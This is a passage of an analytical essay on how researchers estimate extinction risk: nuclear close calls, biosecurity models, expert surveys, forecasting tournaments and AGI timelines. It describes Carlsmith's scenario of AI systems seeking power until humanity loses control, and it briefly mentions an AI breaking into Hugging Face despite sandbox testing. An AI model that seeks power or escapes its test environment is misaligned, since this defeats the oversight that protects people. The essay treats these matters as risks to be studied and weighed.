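Near misses can supplement such a short history. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors use the lower end of Kennedy's odds that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to war, which was one in three. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest upper limit on the annual risk from natural causes. They take this as evidence that human-made risks greatly exceed natural ones.

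The calculation combines a politician's recollection with an assumed probability of extinction for what was probably the most dangerous year. If the crisis was the only danger in 81 years, the average risk was about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is within two of the three limits in the table. Other crises would raise the average by an amount that depends on how close each one came to war.

A count of close calls does not show how likely nuclear war was. The Lancet commission counted 21 between 1948 and 2010, all of which ended without nuclear war. If each had carried a 10% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war every time would still have been 0.9²¹, or about 11%. The count is therefore consistent with a high risk of war per incident, but also with a very low one, because a false alarm that officers quickly recognise may show that the safeguards work.

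*When Communication Enables Catastrophe* uses documented close calls to estimate an annual hazard of roughly 0.1% to 1% for civilisations that keep nuclear weapons on high alert. It finds that the hazard fell substantially after the Cold War, but that the period since is too short to reveal much about the present level. Its description of these results as far above the natural extinction rate is misleading, because a civilisation can collapse without the species dying out.

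### Three estimates for biological catastrophe

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses three methods to estimate the chance that a biological catastrophe ends humanity.

| Model | Starting point | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An informal survey at a 2008 conference | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 |
| 2 | Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
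| 3 | Deaths in past terrorist attacks and wars | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from the survey, which measures opinion and gives its lower figure for natural pandemics and its upper figure for engineered ones. The other two models draw more on historical data, but each requires a guess at the last step.

Model 2 starts from a 2015 risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an American laboratory accident with a potentially pandemic pathogen would cause a global pandemic. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the figure. They then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, and got an annual chance of a pandemic between 0.016% and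 0.8%. Finally, they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation. They call this number, which corresponds to e in Cotton-Barratt's formula, "somewhat arbitrary", and the laboratory evidence supports only c and g.

Model 3 uses a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the size of a disaster makes it less likely by a constant factor. For biological and chemical terrorism, earlier research put that factor at about three. The chance that an attack kills at least x people is then x^(−0.5), or about 1 in 70,000 for five billion deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on this scale would lead to extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gave 0.5 in a million.

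This estimate extrapolates from attacks that killed a few people to one that kills most of the species, so small changes in the inputs greatly change the result. Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut it to about a ninth. The formula also assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but in the cited record only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 killed anyone. Counting only fatal attacks would cut the result to about a fortieth. Single events can similarly affect estimates of ordinary pandemics. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises an estimate of 3.3 million deaths a year from diseases that pass from animals to people, because the 1918 flu alone raised that figure almost tenfold.

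A larger omission lowers the estimates. Both historical models leave out future advances that would make biological weapons much easier to build, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider these advances the main source of the risk. They warn that their ranges could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but add that this uncertainty is not reassuring, because when an estimate is already very low, the true figure has much more room to be higher than lower.

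### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give this last point a mathematical form. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated the chance if its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

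Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a one in a million risk of catastrophe, which makes the overall risk about 1,000 times the report's figure.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because he didn't know that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model, and a bomb they expected to yield four to eight megatons yielded 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another used metric ones. For a general error rate, Ord and his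 co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals.

Their main example is the particle collider. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva began operating, some people feared that the collisions might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The main reassurance was that the Moon and stars have survived billions of years of cosmic rays, many at far higher energies than any collider can reach.

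An influential 1999 analysis used this kind of argument to put the risk from the New York collider below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of a flaw somewhere was about 0.3%, far higher than the risk it was meant to measure. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety case had ignored observer selection. They repaired it with their limit of one sterilisation per billion years. Because natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as the collider would, this limit put the collider's annual risk below one in a trillion. Ord and colleagues cite this episode as evidence that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety case, but it is weaker evidence than they thought if Thomas is right about observer selection.

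For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists had published no probability at all, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main analysis of the black hole danger, mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Put that into the formula, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed and a 0.15% chance of disaster if it is:

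P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁴⁰ × 0.9999 + 0.0015 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The first term disappears. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the result equals about 1,000 expected deaths, which Ord and his co-authors use as an illustrative acceptable limit. They thought it too bold to put the chance of disaster, if there is a flaw, below 0.15% without a substantive argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be treated as final.

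But the expected death toll depends almost entirely on that 0.15%, and they admit that nobody knows what the number should be. Expected deaths would be below one if it were one in a million, and 6,500 if it were 1%. A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence but provides no evidence of danger, so the danger is as plausible as it was without the argument. For a black hole to swallow the Earth, several unlikely things would have to be true at once.

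The correction can inflate almost any risk. If we allow a 1% chance that the case for a new telescope's safety is flawed, and a 1% chance that the telescope would then destroy the world, the risk is 1 in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The second 1% is absurd, because nobody can say how a telescope would destroy the world. Ord and colleagues anticipate this problem with the example of dropping a pencil. They reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. But this reply no longer applies once someone proposes even a speculative mechanism, and such mechanisms are easy to invent.

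Several independent arguments are a better safeguard than one very careful argument. If two arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The black hole analysis used three arguments. Black holes this small should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced some that stopped inside the Earth. If both of these arguments failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments rely on current physics, so they are not fully independent, but a single mistake would be unlikely to defeat them all.

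The correction should also apply to arguments that a technology is dangerous. Someone who calculates a 99% chance of catastrophe may also have made a mistake, and allowing for that will usually lower the figure. Moderate estimates change little, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the worry that concern about AI relies on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss, because the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply depends on those probabilities being sound, and none of the methods described so far produced them.

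### From limits to estimates

An upper limit can refute a claim that a risk is high, but it can't show that the risk is high enough to matter, which is what the second premise requires. The upper limits on the risk of natural extinction help the argument only indirectly, by showing that if the total risk this century is several per cent, nearly all of it must come from human activity.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's two historical models put the biological extinction risk at no more than about 1 in 7,000 per century. For the true figure to be several per cent, new biotechnology would have to make the danger a few hundred times greater than the historical record suggests. That could be true, but it would have to be supported by evidence about the technology itself, for example on how much skill and equipment someone needs to design a pathogen.

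Physical limits are more precise, but they apply to a technology only if something similar has already happened in nature. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, which is evidence that similar collisions in particle colliders are safe. There is no such evidence for mirror bacteria or AI that can outthink people because, as far as anyone knows, neither has ever occurred in nature. *Extinction of the human species* notes that researchers often have to rely mainly on the subjective judgement of experts for unprecedented developments like these.

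## Estimating the probability from expert judgement

Another way to estimate the probability of extinction is to ask people who have thought about the danger. They can consider factors that the historical record leaves out, such as how fast a technology is improving. Researchers have done this since at least 2008, and the median estimates for human extinction by 2100 range from 1% to 19%, depending on whom they asked and how.

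### The Oxford survey and Ord's estimates

The 19% comes from an informal survey at a conference on global catastrophic risk held in Oxford in July 2008 (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). Participants gave their best guesses at the probability that each of several dangers would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100. Both pandemic figures in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's first model come from this survey.

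The highest medians for extinction were 5% for superintelligent AI and 5% for molecular nanotechnology weapons, which would come from machines that assemble matter molecule by molecule. Nobody has built such weapons, and later surveys seldom ask about them, so the answers partly reflect what worried people in 2008. Oddly, the median for AI was 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction, as though nobody would survive an AI disaster on that scale. For all wars together, the medians were 30% for a billion deaths and 4% for extinction.

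Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry about them more than most experts do.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the total risk of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction, at 1 in 6 over the following century. This included 10% from AI whose goals conflict with human interests, about 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. These are one philosopher's considered judgements. In *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander presents Ord's total as a 16% chance of extinction by 2100, which changes both the outcome and the end date.

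### Surveys of AI researchers

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey of AI specialists in 2012 and 2013. One group was the 100 most cited authors in the field, of whom 29 replied. Across all groups, respondents saw about a one in three chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity, a much wider category than extinction. The low response also matters, because if the 71 who did not reply all thought the risk of extinction was close to zero, the median for the whole hundred would be close to zero, whatever the 29 said.

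The research group AI Impacts has since run much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the third, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance of such an outcome only if it resulted from human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so many respondents probably had no settled estimate and were influenced by the wording. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

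According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 all gave some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. They left out disempowerment, which the survey question also covered. Critics also noted that only 17% of the researchers approached for the 2022 round had replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader, Katja Grace, replies that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

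Grace's team surveyed researchers for a fourth time in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, so the opinions in the newest large survey are almost two years old and predate the Hugging Face incident. A more recent poll covers a much narrower group of 59 people who attended a summit on existential security in February 2026, most of them prominent in AI safety or the study of existential risk. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. They know the arguments well, but many chose their careers because they already found those arguments convincing.

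### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Surveys take a few minutes and give respondents little reason to think hard. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their numbers.

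It is difficult to pay people for accuracy when the outcome won't be known until 2100, and impossible if the outcome is extinction. Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock had proposed a new generation of forecasting tournaments to deal with such problems in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments and used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more by correctly predicting what the other forecasters will say. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to make an effort, but it measures agreement with the group, and the group may be wrong.

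Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000, which is slightly easier to reach than everyone dying. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The table compares the extinction figures with the earlier estimates.

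| Source | Outcome | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 1% |

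For each individual risk, the experts' figure is the median estimate of specialists in that risk. The gap between experts and superforecasters, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, a reversal too large for different definitions to explain.

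Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that in four months of discussion, neither side materially changed the other's views. They would find this puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence impartially, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when no result will soon show whether they were right. Participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

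Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI risk seriously, gives a more practical explanation in an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes. The debate covered 59 questions, so nobody spent long on the main disagreements about AI. Among the experts he met, he noticed none with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so by the end many of the people who were supposed to do the persuading had left. When the organisers went back to some of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most had not changed their minds.

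The make-up of the groups may explain some of the difference. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material on AI may also have influenced participants. It listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%.

A survey of college graduates, run alongside the tournament, gives a more serious reason for caution. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate for extinction was 5%. When the organisers asked for odds instead, and gave examples of rare events, the median fell to 1 in 15 million. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities and would probably shift less, but nobody tested them in the same way. Even a tenfold shift could still matter, because it would be as large as the gap between experts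 and superforecasters on AI.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines, partly to find out whether accurate forecasters tend to be more or less worried about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

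Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

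The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than the educated public but did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so the results give little reason to trust either the worried or the unworried forecasters more.

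The superforecasters' expectation of slow AI progress explains only part of their scepticism, so their mistakes about AI are limited evidence that their 0.38% is too low. When the organisers later asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%. Many participants pointed to the difficulty of reaching people in remote places, the same obstacle that RAND's team identified, and AI's gold-medal performance in mathematics has little bearing on it.

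### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can also divide a catastrophe into steps, estimate each one and multiply. The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered the period up to 2070 and gave six steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened:

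1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced skills, make plans and understand how to gain power in the world (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems do seek power in ways that cause great damage, for example more than $1 trillion (65%).
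5. This grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are for existential catastrophe, and an estimate for extinction would also have to include the probability that the people who had lost power would then die.

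This method lets a critic dispute one step without rejecting the rest. However, small errors in the same direction can change the product considerably. Lowering each of Carlsmith's estimates by ten percentage points reduces the product to 1.6%. Raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, increases it to almost 13%.

The product also leaves out every route to disaster that does not pass through all six steps. A terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen, for example, without the AI seeking any power. If such routes carried a separate 3% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − (0.95 × 0.97), or about 8%. The result also depends on the number of steps, because people who are unsure tend to choose a middling figure for each. Six steps at 60% give 4.7%, and ten steps at 60% give 0.6%, so dividing the same story into more steps can lower the estimate without any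 new evidence. People can also underestimate the risk if they judge a later step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, the chance that it goes on to disempower humanity is much higher than it looks today.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI forecasts, Bates objects to using a single number for each step when people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude. He allows for uncertainty about every step. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, and he concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

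Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally plausible. The four combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, which average 25% even though three of them are below 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to the high case, produces about 12.5%. Readers of *Dissolving AI Risk*, the version Bates posted on a forum, questioned his use of this method, and he accepted that there was a reasonable argument for a simple average. For a policymaker who can't tell which of the four cases is real, the simple average is the right figure, because a quarter of such situations would end in catastrophe. Bates may be right that the world is probably in one of the safer cases, but the overall risk is still higher than the risk in a typical case.

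### The objection that the numbers are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept forecasts of human extinction from AI as an academic exercise but think governments should not act on them. They argue that a state can legitimately restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, only if it gives them a better justification than a forecaster's hunch. They think a forecaster can justify a probability only with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record.

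Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class, a set of similar events in which to count how often something happens. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents. For AI extinction, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The pseudonymous critic titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low probability of extinction. It would also describe today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

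Researchers can sometimes use theory instead of past cases to estimate a risk. Astronomers can work out how often large asteroids hit from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, and they use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, the main unknowns are technical progress and government, and nobody has a tested theory of either. Some researchers have estimated the computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but this doesn't help estimate whether people could control AGI.

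The only remaining support is the forecaster's record, and Narayanan and Kapoor show why it is inadequate for rare events. If two forecasters always know the true probability, but the second never reports a figure below 1%, the second will report a one in a million risk as 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. But their forecasts differ so rarely, and by so little, that reliably showing that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Underestimates are much easier to detect. Under the first rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does better to err on the high side.

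They have other reasons to suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That is a political judgement, and it would not reassure someone who only wanted to know how large the risk is. They also advise giving more weight to superforecasters than to AI experts. That advice looks weaker now that the tournament's first questions have resolved, because the two groups did about equally well overall and the experts did better on AI.

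### The replies

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, answered them within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024). He points out that governments already regulate risks they can't measure precisely, including pandemics and genetic modification. He also disputes the claim that history is no guide, noting that AI already exceeds human ability in narrow fields such as chess, that existing systems have pursued goals their designers did not intend, and that humans and invasive species have driven less capable animals to extinction. He suggests using such precedents to estimate the probability of each part, then multiplying the probabilities.

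These precedents show that the steps are possible, but they help much less in choosing between 1% and 50% for each step, and the product depends on that choice. No species has designed the competitor that replaced it, so the biological cases leave out the stage at which humans would have the most control. Tokson also overstates the survey evidence when he writes that a majority of AI experts give a 10% or higher probability of extinction or its equivalent. In 2023, 38% to 51% of respondents did so, depending on the version of the question, so at most one version produced a bare majority.

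His argument about ordinary regulation is stronger. A government that refuses to use uncertain probabilities still has to decide, and leaving a technology alone also depends on a judgement about how dangerous it is. One reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about that. Avoiding numbers doesn't solve the problem, because words such as "negligible" are also claims about probability, and people understand them differently.

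A policymaker may not need a precise figure. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost whenever it addresses an extinction risk above 0.1%. The median expert's 3% and the median superforecaster's 0.38% would then support the same decision, though the first is about eight times the second. The tournament provides some evidence that people reason this way, since both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks.

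This reply works only if the risk is above the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor think even the superforecasters' figure could be a vast overestimate, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave numbers close to zero. The threshold also depends on the policy. Requiring companies to report dangerous incidents places little burden on them and could make sense at a very low risk, whereas halting AI development would need a much higher one. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a range of estimates, including a negligible risk, so the two sides are closer on measures that impose little burden than they appear from their arguments.

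Another reader of the essay commented that a forecast of extinction already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. Some tournament participants gave low figures partly because they expected governments to regulate AI successfully. Even if forecasts were more accurate, a government that took such figures as a reason not to regulate would remove one of the reasons they were low.

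## Estimating when the danger arrives and when to act

The third premise of the argument is that the danger may arrive before institutions are ready for it. A probability of extinction by 2100 isn't enough to judge whether it will, because the danger could come in five years or in seventy, and governments take years to prepare.

### Three dates and a lead time

The capability date is when somebody can first do the dangerous thing. The diffusion date, which may be much later, is when it has become cheap and many people can do it. The starting date is when governments must begin work for their rules to be in force in time.

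The deadline for regulating a technology depends on who or what would cause the harm. An AI that escaped its developers' control could be dangerous the first time anyone built it, so the rules would have to be ready by the time someone could build one. If the main worry is terrorists who need cheap equipment and published methods, governments have until those become available.

Rules for a new technology can take years or decades to come into force. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did so in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima, and by then five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but the duties for high-risk systems were postponed and will apply from December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

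Suppose rules take ten years to prepare, and a forecaster gives a 5% chance that a dangerous capability will exist by 2028, 10% by 2031, 25% by 2036, 50% by 2046 and 80% by 2076. The remaining 20% is the chance that it arrives later or never.

| Work starts | Rules are ready | Chance that the capability comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2031 | 10% |
| 2026 | 2036 | 25% |
| 2036 | 2046 | 50% |

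A government that needs ten years to prepare, and starts ten years before the median date, has an even chance of being late. The early part of the forecast therefore matters more than the median. Between 2036 and 2046, the probability that the danger has arrived rises by about 2.5 percentage points a year, so starting in 2027 instead of 2026 adds about 2.5 points to the chance of being late. The delay makes sense only if its benefit exceeds about 2.5% of the loss from being late.

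A shorter lead time has the same effect as an earlier start. If the government could prepare in five years, it could begin in 2026 and still be ready in 2031. The Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 brief takes this approach. It describes many of the risks as too unknown, and some as too distant, for policies against a specific outcome, and recommends that governments put themselves in a position to act quickly. A later deadline also helps. If the danger arrives only when the capability spreads, eight years after it is first developed, rules ready in 2036 will be late only if the capability exists by 2028, which has a 5% chance of happening.

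The drawback of starting now is that the rules may be ready long before anyone needs them. Under the same forecast, there is a 50% chance that they will be ready at least ten years early and a 20% chance of at least forty.

### The 2014 list after twelve years

The brief said that its four technologies would pose global risks "over the next few decades", so 2026 is early to judge that prediction, but it is already possible to see which of the technologies have advanced.

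Synthetic biology has advanced considerably. In 2018 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans reported that it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments for about $100,000. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. Both teams were experts with good laboratories, so their results are better evidence of when a capability arrives than of how widely it has spread. As far as anyone knows, nobody has caused a pandemic with an engineered pathogen, though the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross the company's threshold for novel biological or chemical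 weapons.

When using a technology is a political decision, the date it becomes available is a poor forecast of when it will be used. The brief described geoengineering as already within reach in 2014, but no country appears to have tried to cool the planet with it since. Harvard researchers gave up a small outdoor experiment in 2024 after years of opposition, and an American start-up, Make Sunsets, has released balloons of sulphur dioxide in amounts far too small to affect the climate.

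Distributed manufacturing has produced better guns. In 2020, designers published plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that people can make without regulated gun parts. Fighters in Myanmar have carried it. Home machines that assemble products atom by atom have not appeared, nor has the wider nuclear proliferation that the brief suggested distributed manufacturing could bring.

AI has advanced the most since the brief, which described AGI as existing only in "very primitive forms" and cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 10% chance of AI being able to do most human jobs within two decades, and a 50% chance by 2050. Those dates have not yet arrived, but AI systems have already won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and broken into Hugging Face. The break-in also shows that one of the brief's remedies, testing new AI in safe virtual environments, can fail.

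The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence against the brief. It used a 10% chance of technological catastrophe per century, or about 1.3% over twelve years, so a catastrophe in that time was unlikely even if the brief was right. Technical progress is a better test, and the brief did fairly well on it. It gave the most space to synthetic biology and AGI, the two technologies it described as threats to human survival, and those fields have advanced the most. But it gave forecast dates only for AGI, and a government that had divided its effort equally among the four technologies would have put half of it into the two that changed least. The brief also omitted mirror life, which Adamala and her colleagues warned about ten years later and thought was at least a decade away.

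One list of four items can't establish how reliable such lists are, but it suggests that they are more useful for deciding what to watch than for setting a ten-year budget, and that they should be revised often.

### How far forecasts of AGI disagree

AI forecasts published in 2026 range from 2028 to the middle of the century, partly because they concern different kinds of AI. Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, has two questions on general AI, and the figures here come from its July 2026 question list. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his forecast in May, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May and published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their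 AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a hard video game | August 2028 |
| Jack Clark | An AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | General AI: one system that passes a two-hour Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and can assemble a complicated model car | October 2032 |
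| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The forecasts in the last two rows assume that most of the panel's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Since 2050 is the median date under this assumption, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. The overall chance passes 50% later, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore overstates the forecast.

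Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. Language models passed the school exam in Metaculus's easier question years ago, so its date depends partly on when one system meets all four conditions. A person could expect that in 2028 but not expect an AI that outperforms nearly every lawyer, accountant and engineer until 2050. The median in the 2014 brief's survey was also 2050, but for an AI able to do most jobs. If researchers now give the same year for something harder, they may expect AI to advance sooner than the earlier respondents did.

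Other disagreements concern evidence, especially whether recent progress will continue. METR, which tests AI systems, measures how long a task takes skilled humans when an AI can complete it half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put this length at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March, and said that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure longer lengths. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. They forecast milestones such as an "automated coder", an AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. This is a much narrower milestone than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI.

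Seven doublings from 16 hours would bring the task length to about 2,000 hours, or a year's work for one person. That would happen in mid-2028 at four months per doubling, in late 2028 at 4.5 months, and in spring 2030 at the seven-month pace that METR found for 2019 to 2025. The choice among these doubling times therefore moves the date by less than two years. It matters far more whether the trend continues, and whether an AI that succeeds half the time on such tasks can do a whole job.

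In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists traces many of these disputes to the histories people have in mind. Those who see AI as a mirage compare it with cryptocurrencies and with earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment. Others see it as a normal technology like electricity, which transformed factories only after decades of reorganisation. A third group expects autonomous systems that outclass people, and draws comparisons with biological evolution. The groups also look at different evidence. A test score may show what a system can do at its best, while a failed project in a hospital or an office shows whether people can rely on it.

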